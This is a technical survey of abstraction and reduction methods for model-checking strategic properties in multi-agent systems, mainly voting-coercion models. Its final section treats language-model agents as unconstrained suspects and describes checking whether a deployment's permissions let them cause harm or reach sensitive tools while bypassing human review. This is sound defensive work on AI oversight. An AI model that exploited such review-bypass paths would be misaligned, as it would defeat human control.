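The modeller can also remove a variable only at certain locations. Inside this scope, the program resets the variable to its default value, so that it no longer distinguishes states. The program then makes one copy of each edge leaving the scope for every value the variable might have had. This is useful for a variable that matters early in the process and has no effect later.

EasyAbstract, Jamroga and Kim's tool for this, takes a Uppaal file and a list of variables. It writes a new Uppaal file, which the user can open in the graphical editor to inspect the changes. The tool never builds the global model, but the combined graph of locations can still become too large, since four locations per agent give 4ⁿ combinations for n agents. If all voters are copies of one template, the tool can estimate the values from that template alone. This is much faster, but it ignores which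 steps need a partner, so it may include more values that never occur.

The user still has to choose which variables to remove. According to Kim and colleagues, the property must not depend on the removed variables, or the check may be inconclusive. The removed variables must also be largely independent of the ones that stay, or the model hardly shrinks. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to automate this choice and recommend asking someone who knows the system.

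### What a verdict on the reduced model proves

A may-abstraction has at least all the behaviour of the original, and a must-abstraction has only behaviour that the original has. The method produces either one, depending on whether the estimate contains every value that could occur or only values that certainly occur. For a universal temporal property, the verdicts have these consequences:

| Reduced model | Verdict | Original model |
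|---|---|---|
| may-abstraction | true | true |
| may-abstraction | false | undecided |
| must-abstraction | true | undecided |
| must-abstraction | false | false |

The proof uses a relation called simulation. A model N simulates a model M if the initial states match, matching states satisfy the same basic propositions, and every step in M has a corresponding step in N that leads to a matching state. Every run of M then has a counterpart in N, so a property that holds on all runs of N also holds on all runs of M. The may-abstraction simulates the original model, and the original model simulates the must-abstraction.

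The formula must not contain a removed variable. In the voter-coercer model, AG(¬disobeyed ∨ Kref = 1) means that the voter can't refuse without the coercer noticing. It is true in the reduced model and therefore in the original. AG(¬obeyed ∨ Kvt = vt), meaning that the coercer learns the true vote of an obedient voter, is also true in the original, but it can't be checked in the reduced model because vt has been removed.

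The guarantee can fail for formulas with F if a run can get stuck. Jamroga and Kim add a loop to every state that has no way out, but their correctness proof matches only steps that come from edges, not these loops. Suppose a voter's form moves on only if she has signed it, and she may forget to sign. In the original model, an unsigned form stays where it is forever, so AF sent is false. If the modeller removes the variable *signed*, one copy of the edge can always fire, so the reduced state gets no loop and AF sent becomes true. Later work by Kim and colleagues avoids the problem by considering only runs that never get stuck. The problem does not affect the experiments described below, because they all check that some condition holds in every reachable state, and a loop adds no new states.

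Must-abstractions have been of little use. They can keep a value only where the variable certainly has it, so at most one value survives at each location. In the voter-coercer model, no value is certain at *voted*, so the edge on which the voter hands over her proof disappears. In their preprint, Jamroga and Kim test must-abstractions on the false property that the election authority has sent packages to all voters by the time it collects the votes. The reduced models were far smaller, but Uppaal found a violation almost instantly even in the originals, because it can stop at the first one. Kim and colleagues dropped must-abstraction in the 2025 study.

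### Postal voting

The main test of the method is a simplified postal election with one election authority and a growing number of voters. Each voter declares whether she wants to receive her papers by post or collect them in person. The authority records these declarations and sends out the packages. The voters return their forms, possibly blank or unsigned, and the authority counts the valid ones. The formula to check rules out a form of ballot stuffing:

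AG(votes counted ≤ packages sent ≤ number of voters)

Jamroga and Kim compared the original with three may-abstractions. One removes each voter's memory of her vote and of whether she signed. Another removes the record of how each package was delivered, but only in the locations where it no longer matters. The last combines the two. With three candidates, Uppaal generated these numbers of states:

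| Voters | Original | No memory of the vote | No delivery record | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 529 | 217 | 214 | 120 |
| 3 | 10,900 | 2,200 | 2,440 | 838 |
| 4 | 236,000 | 22,600 | 29,900 | 5,940 |
| 5 | 5.16 million | 230,000 | 379,000 | 42,100 |
| 6 | out of memory | 2.31 million | 4.87 million | 297,000 |
| 7 | out of memory | 22.8 million | out of memory | 2.08 million |
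| 8 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | 14.4 million |

The formula was true in every completed case, so every verdict on a reduced model was conclusive. This is not very surprising, because the formula only compares totals and does not depend on who voted for whom. With five voters, checking took 25 seconds on the original model and 0.4 seconds on the smallest version.

Abstraction raised the limit from six voters to nine with one candidate, from six to eight with two, and from five to eight with three. Both the preprint and the published paper state that the limit rose from six to nine with three candidates, but their tables contradict this. The preprint's table lists nine voters with three candidates as a memory failure for every version, and the published table omits that row.

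The absolute limits are partly due to the equipment. Jamroga and Kim used a laptop and a 32-bit version of Uppaal, which can address at most four gigabytes of memory. The preprint reports 113 million states for the original model with six voters and three candidates, about 380 times as many as in the smallest reduced version.

Removing the voters' memory also makes the number of states depend much less on the number of candidates. With five voters, going from one candidate to three multiplies the states by more than nine in the original model but nearly doubles them in the smallest version.

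Real elections need more detail than this model has. Kim, Jamroga and Ryan (2022), in *Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting*, modelled the 2020 Polish presidential election with many possible human mistakes. Voters could write to the wrong office, leave an envelope unsealed, misplace the cross or forget to sign, and municipal offices could send out ballots without a valid stamp. Each possible mistake adds values to track. Model checking scaled badly until they removed variables, and they left open whether the method works on realistic models of human behaviour.

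### Forced abstention and forced participation

Kim and colleagues extended the method to models with clocks and applied it to coercion in a model inspired by Estonian elections. A voter first registers for postal voting, internet voting or a polling station, each open during its own time window. She then votes for a candidate, casts an invalid ballot or abstains. Afterward she meets the coercer once and may show him how, or whether, she voted. When the election closes, he punishes everyone who has shown him nothing.

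The coercer follows a fixed rule. To force abstention, he punishes every voter except those who show that they did not vote. To force participation, he punishes those who show that they did not vote and those who refuse to show anything. The two formulas are:

- AG(not punished → abstained): a voter can avoid the penalty only by staying away.
- AG(not punished → took part): a voter can avoid the penalty only by taking part.

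Both formulas are true when voters cannot vote again, so both threats work against this system. With revoting, the formula for forced participation stays true, but Uppaal took less than a second to find a run that violates the formula for forced abstention. Presumably the voter proves that she has not voted and then votes.

The study compares three abstractions, each of which removes more than the one before:

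- the election authority's tally and its count of participants;
- also each voter's chosen way of voting;
- also the record of participation and punishment for every voter except one.

The last abstraction keeps one voter's history and removes the other voters' histories, which works because the formulas concern only that voter. The table compares the abstract model with the original for forced abstention without revoting. It counts symbolic states, one for each zone of clock values.

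| Voters | Original, 1 candidate | Reduced, 1 candidate | Original, 3 candidates | Reduced, 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 39 | 170 | 59 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 470 | 13,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 5,300 | 1.0 million | 22,000 |
| 4 | 13 million | 58,000 | 79 million | 400,000 |
| 5 | out of memory | 620,000 | out of memory | 7.1 million |
| 6 | out of memory | 6.3 million | out of memory | 120 million |
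| 7 | out of memory | 64 million | – | – |

With seven voters and two candidates, even the best abstraction ran out of memory. The limits for forced participation were the same. When voters could vote again, the original model failed beyond three voters, while the best abstraction reached six voters with one candidate and five voters with three candidates.

With four voters and three candidates, abstraction reduced memory use from about 7 gigabytes to 45 megabytes and running time from six minutes to five seconds. The largest completed check, on a less reduced version with six voters and two candidates, covered 300 million symbolic states and used about 26 of the server's 32 gigabytes of memory. The state count is more than three times that of the largest model STV has checked for strategic abilities, although the two tools count different kinds of state.

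Removing only the tally and the participation count left the number of states unchanged in every row. This is probably because both totals follow from the individual voters' actions, which the model still records. Two states that agree on everything else also agree on the totals, so deleting the totals merges no states. A modeller who looked only for variables with many possible values might well have removed the tally first.

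### A network of learning agents

The method also works outside elections. Jamroga and Kim tested EasyAbstract on a ring of learning AI agents much like the network in Kurpiewski's thesis. The model includes an attacker who impersonates an agent and can fake the quality of that agent's model. The agents are simple automata with a few variables, not language-model agents.

The abstraction removed every variable of the learning agents except the quality of their models. With five agents, including the attacker, the number of states fell from 21 million to 150,000. The original version ran out of memory with six agents, while the reduced version handled seven, with 41 million states, and failed with eight.

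### Why the limit moves by only a few agents

If each added agent multiplies the number of states by about b, a model with n agents has roughly c · bⁿ states for some constant c. The published tables make it possible to calculate b before and after abstraction:

| Model | Growth per agent, original | Growth per agent, reduced | Largest case, original → reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal voting, 3 candidates | 22-fold | 7-fold | 5 → 8 voters |
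| Estonian, forced abstention, 1 candidate | 48-fold | 10-fold | 4 → 7 voters |
| Estonian, forced abstention, 3 candidates | 79-fold | 17-fold | 4 → 6 voters |
| Estonian, forced participation with revoting, 1 candidate | 124-fold | 15-fold | 3 → 6 voters |
| Learning agents | 46-fold | 15- to 19-fold | 5 → 7 agents |

These factors come from the largest completed cases and change little from row to row in the larger models. Abstraction therefore lowers the base b, but growth is still exponential.

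A computer that can store S states can handle about log(S/c) / log b agents. If c is similar before and after abstraction, the limit is multiplied by log b / log b′, where b′ is the reduced model's growth factor. For postal voting this is log 22 / log 7, or about 1.6, which matches the increase from five voters to eight. In the five cases above, the multiplier lies between about 1.4 and 1.8. This multiplier hardly depends on the computer, so if a computer could check ten voters without abstraction, abstraction should allow about sixteen.

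Better hardware helps even less than removing variables. If each additional voter multiplies the number of states by 7, doubling the memory raises the limit by about a third of a voter. A model of a postal election with twenty voters would have roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ states even in its smallest version.

A better choice of variables, or a property that depends on fewer of them, could lower b further. But b is at least 2 as long as each agent keeps at least two local states that vary independently of the other agents, so simplifying each agent separately is not enough to stop exponential growth.

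### Who makes the choices that abstraction adds?

Kim, Jamroga and Ryan describe coercion resistance as the coercer's inability to influence the voter's behaviour, and count it among the strategic properties. But in their study of the Polish election they checked mostly properties of runs, because even those were almost too computationally demanding to check. Variable abstraction doesn't solve this problem for strategic properties, since its guarantee covers the path quantifier A but not ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for a chosen coalition.

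The reason is that removing vt leaves three copies of the edge from *voted* to *obeyed*, one for each proof the voter might hand over. In the original model, her earlier vote determines which edge applies, but in the reduced model someone has to choose one.

Suppose the voter chooses among the edges, since they belong to her. Then the formula AG(voted → ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F Kvt = 2) is true in the reduced model, meaning that at any time after voting, she can convince the coercer that she chose candidate 2, even if she chose candidate 1. The formula is false in the original model, because there a voter who chose candidate 1 can prove only that vote.

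Now suppose her opponents choose. In the original model, ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F Kvt = 2 is true at the start, because she can vote for candidate 2 and hand over the proof. In the reduced model, her opponents can swap it for a proof of candidate 1, so the formula is incorrectly false.

Universal properties avoid the problem because they must hold whichever copy anyone picks. For coalition properties, the direction of a possible error depends on who picks the values of the removed variables. If the coalition picks them all, it can look stronger in the reduced model than it is, but never weaker, as long as it sees the whole state. If the opponents pick them all, the coalition can only look weaker. Variable abstraction currently doesn't give the choice consistently to either side, because each copied edge stays with the agent that owned the original. If the modeller removes variables from both sides, both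 gain options, and the verdict may be wrong in either direction.

Removing a variable can also remove information an agent needs. Without vt, a voter cannot base her next move on her own vote, so she loses some of her uniform strategies.

### Alternating simulation

To carry a coalition's abilities from one model to another, the two models need a stronger relation than ordinary simulation. It is called alternating simulation, and it treats the coalition's choices and the other agents' choices differently. Let M and N be two concurrent game structures and A a coalition that sees the whole state. N simulates M in this sense if the initial states match, matching states satisfy the same basic propositions, and the following holds in every pair of matching states:

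For every joint choice of A in M, there is a joint choice of A in N such that, for every response of the other agents in N, there is a response of the other agents in M that leads to matching states.

If A can force φ in M, it can then also force φ in N by translating its winning strategy move by move. Every run the others can produce against the translated strategy in N matches a run they could have produced against the original strategy in M, and the original strategy guarantees φ on all of those runs.

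If the coalition A is empty, it has no choices to match, so only the second half of the condition remains, which requires every step in N to have a matching step in M. M then simulates N in the ordinary sense. The guarantee for variable abstraction is therefore the special case of the empty coalition, whose operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is the same as CTL's universal path quantifier A.

Answering security questions from a reduced model requires alternating simulation in both directions. We can conclude that the defenders can prevent harm only if the original model simulates the reduced one for the defenders. We can conclude that a group of suspects cannot force harm only if the reduced model simulates the original for the suspects. A single reduced model will rarely meet both conditions unless it keeps everything that matters.

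Under imperfect information, matching one move at a time can translate a single action into two different ones in states that look the same to the agent, so the resulting strategy would not be uniform. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) therefore translates strategies with a "strategy simulator" and relates whole histories instead of single states. Its main result is that bisimilar models, where the relation works in both directions, satisfy the same ATL\* formulas for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall.

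### Supplying the strategy by hand

A universal check can still prove that an agent or coalition has an ability if the modeller writes a strategy into the model. The check then only has to show that every run under that strategy meets the goal, which can be done on a may-abstraction.

The Estonian study builds the coercer's rule for punishing voters into the model. The rule depends only on what voters show him, so a real coercer could follow it. When the formula for forced abstention is true, he has a strategy that leaves voters to either stay away or be punished. In the network of learning agents, Jamroga and Kim likewise fixed the attacker's behaviour, so that it always shared the lowest-quality model. They then checked whether at least one other agent always remains compromised.

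A negative result proves much less. The run that violates forced abstention under revoting shows that this coercer can fail, but one with another rule, such as waiting until the polls close to look at any evidence, might still succeed. The run also doesn't show that the voter can escape whatever the others do. Settling either question requires a search over strategies. A fixed rule avoids that search, which is part of why the checks could cover more agents.

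Jamroga and Kim named strategic ability as the next step in both of their 2023 papers, and planned to connect EasyAbstract to MCMAS and STV. However, *Formal Methods For Analysis Of Secure, Reliable, And Verifiable Voting Schemes* (Kim, 2024) relies on temporal model checkers, and the 2025 study adds clocks but still covers only universal properties. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension of variable abstraction to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Other researchers have designed abstractions for ATL, but according to Jamroga and Kim these first need the model's global states or transitions, which variable abstraction was meant to avoid generating.

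## Which other methods shrink or avoid the state space?

Unlike variable abstraction, several methods shrink the model while keeping track of which agent makes which choice, so verdicts about coalitions can carry over from the smaller model to the original. In published tests, these methods let a checker handle at most four more agents. Counting identical agents instead of listing each one could raise the limit much further, but the version proved correct for ATL excludes knowledge operators, which most coercion formulas need. Deductive proofs avoid enumerating states, and AI made them much easier to obtain in 2026.

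### Skipping equivalent orderings

If agents act at their own pace, the model contains every order in which their steps can happen. Suppose ten voters each fill in a form at home. They can finish in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the model has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 global states, one for each set of voters who have finished. If the order makes no difference to the property, partial-order reduction lets a checker follow just one order, which passes through 11 states.

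*Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues, 2020) establishes when the reduction is safe for strategic properties. A step is invisible if it involves no member of the coalition and changes no basic proposition in the formula. Two steps are interchangeable if they involve different agents and at least one of them is invisible. If the coalition is a single coercer and the formula mentions only punishment, a voter filling in a form is an invisible step, so the model needs only one order of two voters' form-filling steps. If both voters belong to the coalition, the model has to keep both orders.

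For coalitions with imperfect information and no memory, the reduction preserves ATL\* formulas that contain neither X nor nested coalition operators. Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) showed that it also works for agents with memory. It does not work for coalitions that see the whole state, presumably because they could react to the order in which other agents act.

The original definitions also ignored runs that stop. Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020) found that this made some losing strategies count as winning, and vice versa. They fixed the definitions, partly by adding silent steps, and proved that the reduction remains correct.

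*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of STV in which the user only has to name the coalition and the relevant propositions, and the tool generates the reduced model from the agents' descriptions. The gain can be small, however, because the reduction removes orderings but not outcomes. If ten voters each choose among three candidates, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of votes remain, whatever order they vote in. The largest Selene model shrank by only 30%.

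### Equivalent models and the ThreeBallot study

Alternating simulation translates a strategy one move at a time, so under imperfect information the translated strategy may no longer be uniform. In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to ThreeBallot*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues avoid this by translating the strategy for a whole group of states at once, using the same groups as the lower approximation.

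If the translation works in both directions, the relation is an alternating bisimulation. The two models then satisfy the same ATL formulas, if the formulas mention no other coalition. This result holds for uniform memoryless strategies.

The researchers applied this to ThreeBallot, a paper voting system without cryptography. Each voter fills in three ballots that are identical except for their ID numbers. She marks her chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. Officials count each candidate's marks and subtract the number of voters, so 8 marks from 5 voters mean 3 votes. Each voter takes home a copy of one of her ballots. Officials then publish all the ballots, so she can look for that one in the published list.

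The study compares three models. One allows every arrangement of a voter's three ballots and copies them onto a public board in random order. Another sorts each voter's ballots first, so it keeps only one arrangement of each set. The smallest has no board and only counts the marks for each candidate. Belardinelli and colleagues proved by hand that all three are bisimilar for an attacker, as long as the formula mentions the votes and not the board. The table gives the number of states in each model that MCMAS could check within two hours.

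| Candidates | Voters | Every arrangement | Sorted ballots | Counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.49 million | 196,388 | 4,406 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 billion | 192 million | 39,201 |
| 2 | 4 | timeout | 226 billion | 3.08 million |
| 2 | 5 | – | – | 65.7 million |
| 3 | 2 | 244 million | 8.10 million | 101,993 |
| 3 | 3 | timeout | 104 billion | 3.81 million |
| 3 | 4 | timeout | timeout | 2.17 billion |

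With two candidates, the smallest model therefore raised the limit from three voters to five, and with three candidates, it raised the limit from two voters to four. With four voters and two candidates, checking took almost 14 minutes on the model with sorted ballots and 2.4 seconds on the one with counts.

Some of these models are more than a thousand times the size of the largest model STV has checked. MCMAS stores sets of states as decision diagrams, and it solved only the easier problem with full information. Its options for uniform strategies gave inconsistent results or crashed. As with the upper approximation, the full-information check was enough because the formula was false.

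The formula means that the attacker, who is also a voter, can make sure of learning how another voter voted:

⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F(published ∧ (voted → K_attacker(the vote)))

The false verdicts are weak evidence that ThreeBallot resists coercion. The models leave out the copy that a voter takes home, which a coercer would ask to see first. Their attacker also has no choice of actions, since he can only vote while the poll is open and wait after it closes. Even when the verdict is false, he may still learn the vote in some elections.

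Using bisimulation requires first finding a smaller model. According to Kurpiewski and colleagues, constructing a reduced bisimilar model automatically is at least as hard as verification, but checking a bisimulation that a person has devised takes only polynomial time. A general proof on paper, like the one for ThreeBallot, also covers models too large to generate.

### Verdicts that can be undefined

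No program can decide every case for coalitions with imperfect information and perfect recall. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) merges each group of states that the coalition's members may confuse into one abstract state, then treats the abstract model as one with full information. This method sometimes gives no verdict.

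The tool builds a "must" version of this model, which underestimates the possible transitions, and a "may" version, which overestimates them. MCMAS checks one or the other, depending on the formula. A true or false result also holds for the original model. If the result is undefined, the tool looks for an abstract state that causes the uncertainty, splits it and checks again.

In the paper's example, a train and a controller have to agree on the left or the right track. One abstract state merges four original states, two where they have agreed on the left track and two where they have agreed on the right. A formula about agreeing on the left is therefore undefined in that abstract state. After the tool splits the state into the two pairs, the formula becomes true. Splitting is not guaranteed to settle every formula, because the problem is undecidable. The method also requires every coalition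 operator in a formula to name the same coalition.

Perfect recall matters for coercion whenever a coercer delays his decision. In the paper's voting model, he receives proof of a vote, waits for some rounds and then decides whether to punish the voter. By then, his current observation no longer shows what he received, so without memory he has to treat all voters alike. Perfect recall lets him spare those who proved a vote for candidate 1 and punish everyone else. In a variant of the model, the tool established this ability after one refinement.

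The main benchmark tests what the voters can achieve together. The paper describes the formula as their ability to avoid punishment, but the printed version requires the coercer to punish exactly those who refuse to give proof. Both versions are false because the coercer is free to punish or spare anyone. With six waiting rounds, the tool took 135 seconds for two voters and almost an hour for three. An earlier method, which limits how far back agents can remember, was usually much faster. But with ten waiting rounds it exceeded two hours, while the three-valued method needed 65 minutes for three voters. None of these cases needed refinement.

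The method extends model checking to agents with unlimited memory, but not to larger groups. Adding a third voter multiplied the running time by 26.

### Checking agents against a summary of the rest

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits one large check into several small ones. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, adapted it to coalitions with imperfect information. Their basic rule works as follows:

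1. The modeller splits the coalition's goal into one goal for each member.
2. For each member, the modeller writes an assumption, a small automaton that describes how the variables the member reads from other agents may change.
3. A checker confirms that everything the neighbouring agents can do fits the assumption.
4. A checker confirms that the member can reach its own goal in a model that contains only itself and the assumption.

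If every check succeeds, the coalition can reach the joint goal in the full system. The rule covers ATL\* formulas without the next-step operator X, for agents with or without memory. When agents have perfect recall, the rule replaces an undecidable question about a coalition with decidable questions about single agents.

The rule can miss abilities that depend on cooperation. Suppose two trains share a tunnel and a controller admits one at a time. Together, the trains can take turns forever, but train 1 alone cannot guarantee that it will keep getting in, because the controller may keep admitting train 2. A more general rule lets the modeller divide the coalition into smaller teams. In principle, that rule can prove every ability the coalition has, but only because one team may contain the whole coalition, and then the division saves no work.

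In the experiments, robots carry packages from a production line to a storage area. One goal was to keep every robot charged until at least one package arrived. The modellers guessed that the first robot could deliver a package by itself, so the others only had to stay charged. In one configuration with three robots, the full model had about 550,000 states and the search timed out. The split version had 27,000 states, and the search took less than a hundredth of a second. With four robots, the search timed out even on the split version.

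The gain was larger when the robots had to work in pairs. The full model ran out of memory with four robots, while the version split into pairs handled six in 0.36 seconds and failed with eight. Splitting a task into single-robot goals also let the fixpoint approximations give conclusive results in cases where they had failed for the whole coalition.

A successful check proves that the coalition has the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the modeller chose a poor split or assumption. The method is therefore better suited to showing that defenders can prevent harm than to showing that suspects cannot cause it. It also needs a goal that divides into separate parts. Mikulski and colleagues say the main difficulties are writing the assumptions and splitting the formula, and they plan to generate the assumptions automatically.

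### Counting identical agents

If several agents run the same program, it often doesn't matter which of them is in which local state. Counter abstraction records only how many agents are in each one. For n agents with k local states, this reduces the kⁿ possible combinations to

C(n + k − 1, k − 1)

which is the number of ways to divide n identical objects among k boxes.

Take three workers, each of which is idle, working or done. There are 3³ = 27 combinations but only C(5, 2) = 10 sets of counts. For example, "two idle, one working, none done" replaces three global states, one for each worker who could be the one working. With four local states, the difference grows quickly:

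| Agents | Combinations | Sets of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 286 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1,771 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |

For a fixed k, the number of possible sets of counts grows polynomially in n rather than exponentially. The polynomial has degree k − 1, so the method works best for agents with few local states. Twenty agents with 20 local states each still have about 69 billion sets of counts.

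The model generally has to track coalition members individually, outside the counters, because each may follow a different strategy. If two of the twenty agents with four local states are in the coalition, the model has up to 4² × C(21, 3) = 21,280 states. This works only if nothing in the system depends on which of the other eighteen agents does what, so a message to one particular agent among them would break the symmetry.

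Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, go further and drop the counts. Their abstract model lists the local states of the few agents that the formula mentions. For all the others, it records only which local states at least one agent occupies. With four local states, there are at most 15 such sets for each type of agent, however many agents there are, so a single check can cover systems of every size.

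Each agent in the framework sees only its own local state and has no memory. Its next state may depend on which actions the other agents take, but not on who takes them or how many do. The formulas don't use the next-step operator X, but they can express, for example, that any two agents of a given type can force an outcome.

The problem is undecidable for such systems in general. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that their abstraction gives the right answer, true or false, for systems that meet two conditions:

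- **Mutual exclusion.** Every local state is either a resource that only one agent can enter at a time, or a state that any number of agents can enter. All agents start in states of the unrestricted kind.
- **Starvation freedom.** If one agent can move only when another performs a certain action at the same time, performing that action leaves the other agent where it is.

The starvation condition prevents agents from being used up. Without it, each time an agent takes a lock, some of the others might have to move into a state they can never leave. Ten agents could then use the lock for only a limited number of rounds. The abstract model records only that some agents are still available, so it would contain runs in which the lock works forever.

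The example has one tunnel, a controller, and any number of ordinary and priority trains. An ordinary train may enter only when no priority train is waiting. Two priority trains can work together to keep ordinary trains out forever, since one can always be waiting while the other is inside. A single priority train can't do this because it has to leave the tunnel and ask to enter again. This is the collusion pattern from the second section, and it holds for any number of other trains.

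Kouvaros and Lomuscio derive these verdicts from the abstract model and report no running times. They note that their technique does not work for knowledge operators. The technique could therefore show that two agents can block a shared resource, but not that a coercer can find out who disobeyed.

### Short strategies, and language models that propose them

Natural ATL (NatATL) reduces the number of strategies instead of the number of states. It considers only strategies that a person could plausibly follow. Such a strategy is an ordered list of rules, and the agent applies the first rule whose condition holds. A coerced voter in Selene could follow this one:

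- If the coercer asks for a tracking number, show the false one.
- Otherwise, wait.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤ᵏγ means that the coalition A can force γ with a strategy whose rules have conditions of total length at most k. A true verdict proves that A can force γ, but a false one proves only that no strategy this short does so. The limit makes sense for a voter who has to remember what to do, but it may underestimate what an attacker running software can do.

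Even short strategies are numerous. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of strategies without memory. The bound is proportional to s^(k²) · a^k, where s is the number of symbols available for conditions and a is the number of actions. With five symbols and three actions, this expression is about 53 million for k = 3 and 12 trillion for k = 4.

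Aruta and colleagues therefore use a language model to suggest strategies. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B receives the states, transitions, coalition, goal and bound k, and generates a list of rules for each member. The model checker VITAMIN then tests whether the rules respect the bound and reach the goal on every run. If they don't, the language model can receive an explanation and generate new rules. An ordinary ATL check can rule out some cases, because a coalition with no winning strategy has none within the bound.

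The outcome counted as correct in 92% of 1,411 cases. In 41 of the others, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected. In the remaining 72, it found no valid strategy, although one might exist according to the ATL check. Some of these 72 answers may have been correct, since the ATL check ignores the bound. The 1,411 cases exclude 51 in which the language model ran out of space for its answer. Counting these as failures lowers accuracy to about 89%.

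NatSTV, a tool that searches all short strategies, took more than five minutes on a model with 12 states and timed out on one with 14. The new pipeline took about 200 seconds on a model with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100. That is still far fewer states than the millions in the voting studies. Because the prompt has to list every state and transition, the method avoids the explosion in the number of strategies but not in the number of states.

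In principle, a language model could read the agents' programs and write a strategy as rules, without needing a list of states. A tool such as Uppaal could then check a universal temporal property with that strategy fixed, on a model already reduced by variable abstraction. Aruta and colleagues did not try this.

The approach is much better at proving ability than inability. One proposal that passes the check proves the ability, however unreliable its source, but a proposal that fails rules out only itself. For the agent with 531,441 possible strategies in the third section, 1,000 different failed proposals would leave 530,441 untested. If a language model finds no way for two agents to collude, that doesn't prove they can't.

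A language model could still help by proposing a strategy for the defenders. If a checker confirms that the strategy prevents harm, the suspects cannot force harm. But the defenders may have no such strategy even when the suspects cannot force harm, as in the matching game.

### Proof without enumerating states

A deductive proof uses the rules of a system instead of enumerating its states. Suppose any number of workers submit payment requests, and a request can be paid only if the approver signs it. Let the approver's strategy be never to sign. At the start, no request has been paid. If none has been paid so far, none will be paid in the next step, because the approver doesn't sign. By induction, ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬paid is true for any number of workers.

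Writing such proofs for realistic systems used to take so much work that many engineers preferred model checking. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (August 2026), Helwer, who works with the specification language TLA⁺, wrote that model checking used to give perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for a fifth of the effort. Automated theorem proving improved so much in the summer of 2026 that this trade-off may no longer hold. Correctness proofs tend to need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics, which suits AI. Engineers can now pay for a decent chance of getting a machine-checked proof, although they probably won't be able to understand it.

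Helwer also says that exploring every state explicitly, which he calls finite-state checking, has been technically obsolete since symbolic methods arrived in the mid-1990s. This is less clear for strategies under imperfect information, where the explicit tool STV handled far larger models of Selene than the symbolic tool MCMAS did.

None of the studies of strategic ability described above used AI-written, machine-checked proofs, but such proofs look well suited to showing that a proposed strategy works, which is an ordinary correctness theorem. Proving that a coalition cannot force an outcome is harder unless the other agents have a strategy that prevents it, because the proof has to cover every strategy the coalition might use.

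Machine-checked proofs could also confirm the general arguments behind these reductions, such as the bisimulation for ThreeBallot or the completeness of the abstraction for trains. Both proofs are hand-written, and such proofs in this field can be wrong, like the complexity argument that He and colleagues corrected.

A proof doesn't show that the formula expresses the intended property. A prover could also prove the faulty coercion formula on the voting slides, and with a long, unreadable proof, a reader might miss a mistake that they would notice from a printed strategy.

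Helwer expects finite-state models to remain useful for testing real programs. Engineers can use a model to generate test cases, or check a running system's logs for behavior the model doesn't allow. Helwer warns that both are very laborious, because almost no existing systems were designed for such tests.

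## How can a deployment of language-model agents be turned into a checkable model?

The configuration of a deployment contains most of a game model: which agents run, which tools each may call, and who must approve a tool call. The language models themselves are too large to describe state by state, so researchers usually model each one as free to choose any action its permissions allow. If no run of the resulting model leads to harm, no language model can cause that harm through the modelled tools, however capable or badly behaved it is. A run that leads to harm shows only that the permissions allow it. Free text and agents that create other agents are the hardest parts to model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ATL check of a deployment of language-model agents.

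### From a configuration to a game

Suppose a company uses two language-model agents to handle invoices. A worker reads incoming mail and files payment requests, and an approver signs or refuses them. The payment service, a conventional program, pays a request of up to €10,000 if the approver has signed it. Larger requests also need the signature of a human supervisor. This deployment translates into a concurrent game structure as follows:

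| In the deployment | In the game |
|---|---|
| the worker, the approver, the supervisor, people who send mail | agents |
| the status of each request, signatures, unread messages | variables that make up the global state |
| tool permissions | the actions available to each agent in each state |
| the code of the payment service | the transition function |
| an approval step | a state that the request can leave only through the approver's choice |
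| prompts, tool results and readable log entries | what each agent observes |
| "a forged request has been paid" | a basic proposition, *bad* |

The payment service is not an agent because it has no choices to make.

The list of actions has to reflect what the tools accept, not what the agents are instructed to do. If the payment service accepts forged requests, the model should include filing one as an action, even if the worker's prompt forbids it. The modeller could leave that action out if the service rejected such requests.

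Before each action, a language-model agent usually rereads its context, which contains its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A memoryless strategy would therefore underestimate what the agent can do, unless the modeller stores the relevant history in variables. When the agent is a suspect, a negative result under full information holds however much the agent remembers.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automated part of this translation. Its program reads workflows from four software libraries for arranging the steps of language-model agents (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes have types, such as language-model call, tool or human review. To test whether a human reviews every use of a sensitive tool, the program deletes all human-review nodes and searches the graph from the start. If it can still reach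 the tool, it prints the path that bypasses review.

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows of their own, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, such as a dead end where the workflow drafts an email but never sends it. Ten had no human review, although some of those may not need it. They included faulty workflows on purpose, so these numbers do not show how common such faults are in practice. On an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds.

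The graph does not record which agent chooses the next step, so a model checker can use it to test claims about every path but not about coalitions. Assigning the edges that leave each node to an agent would turn a workflow without parallel branches into a turn-based game. A standard ATL checker could then analyse it quickly under full information. The modeller would still have to add data that the graph lacks, such as whether a request is forged.

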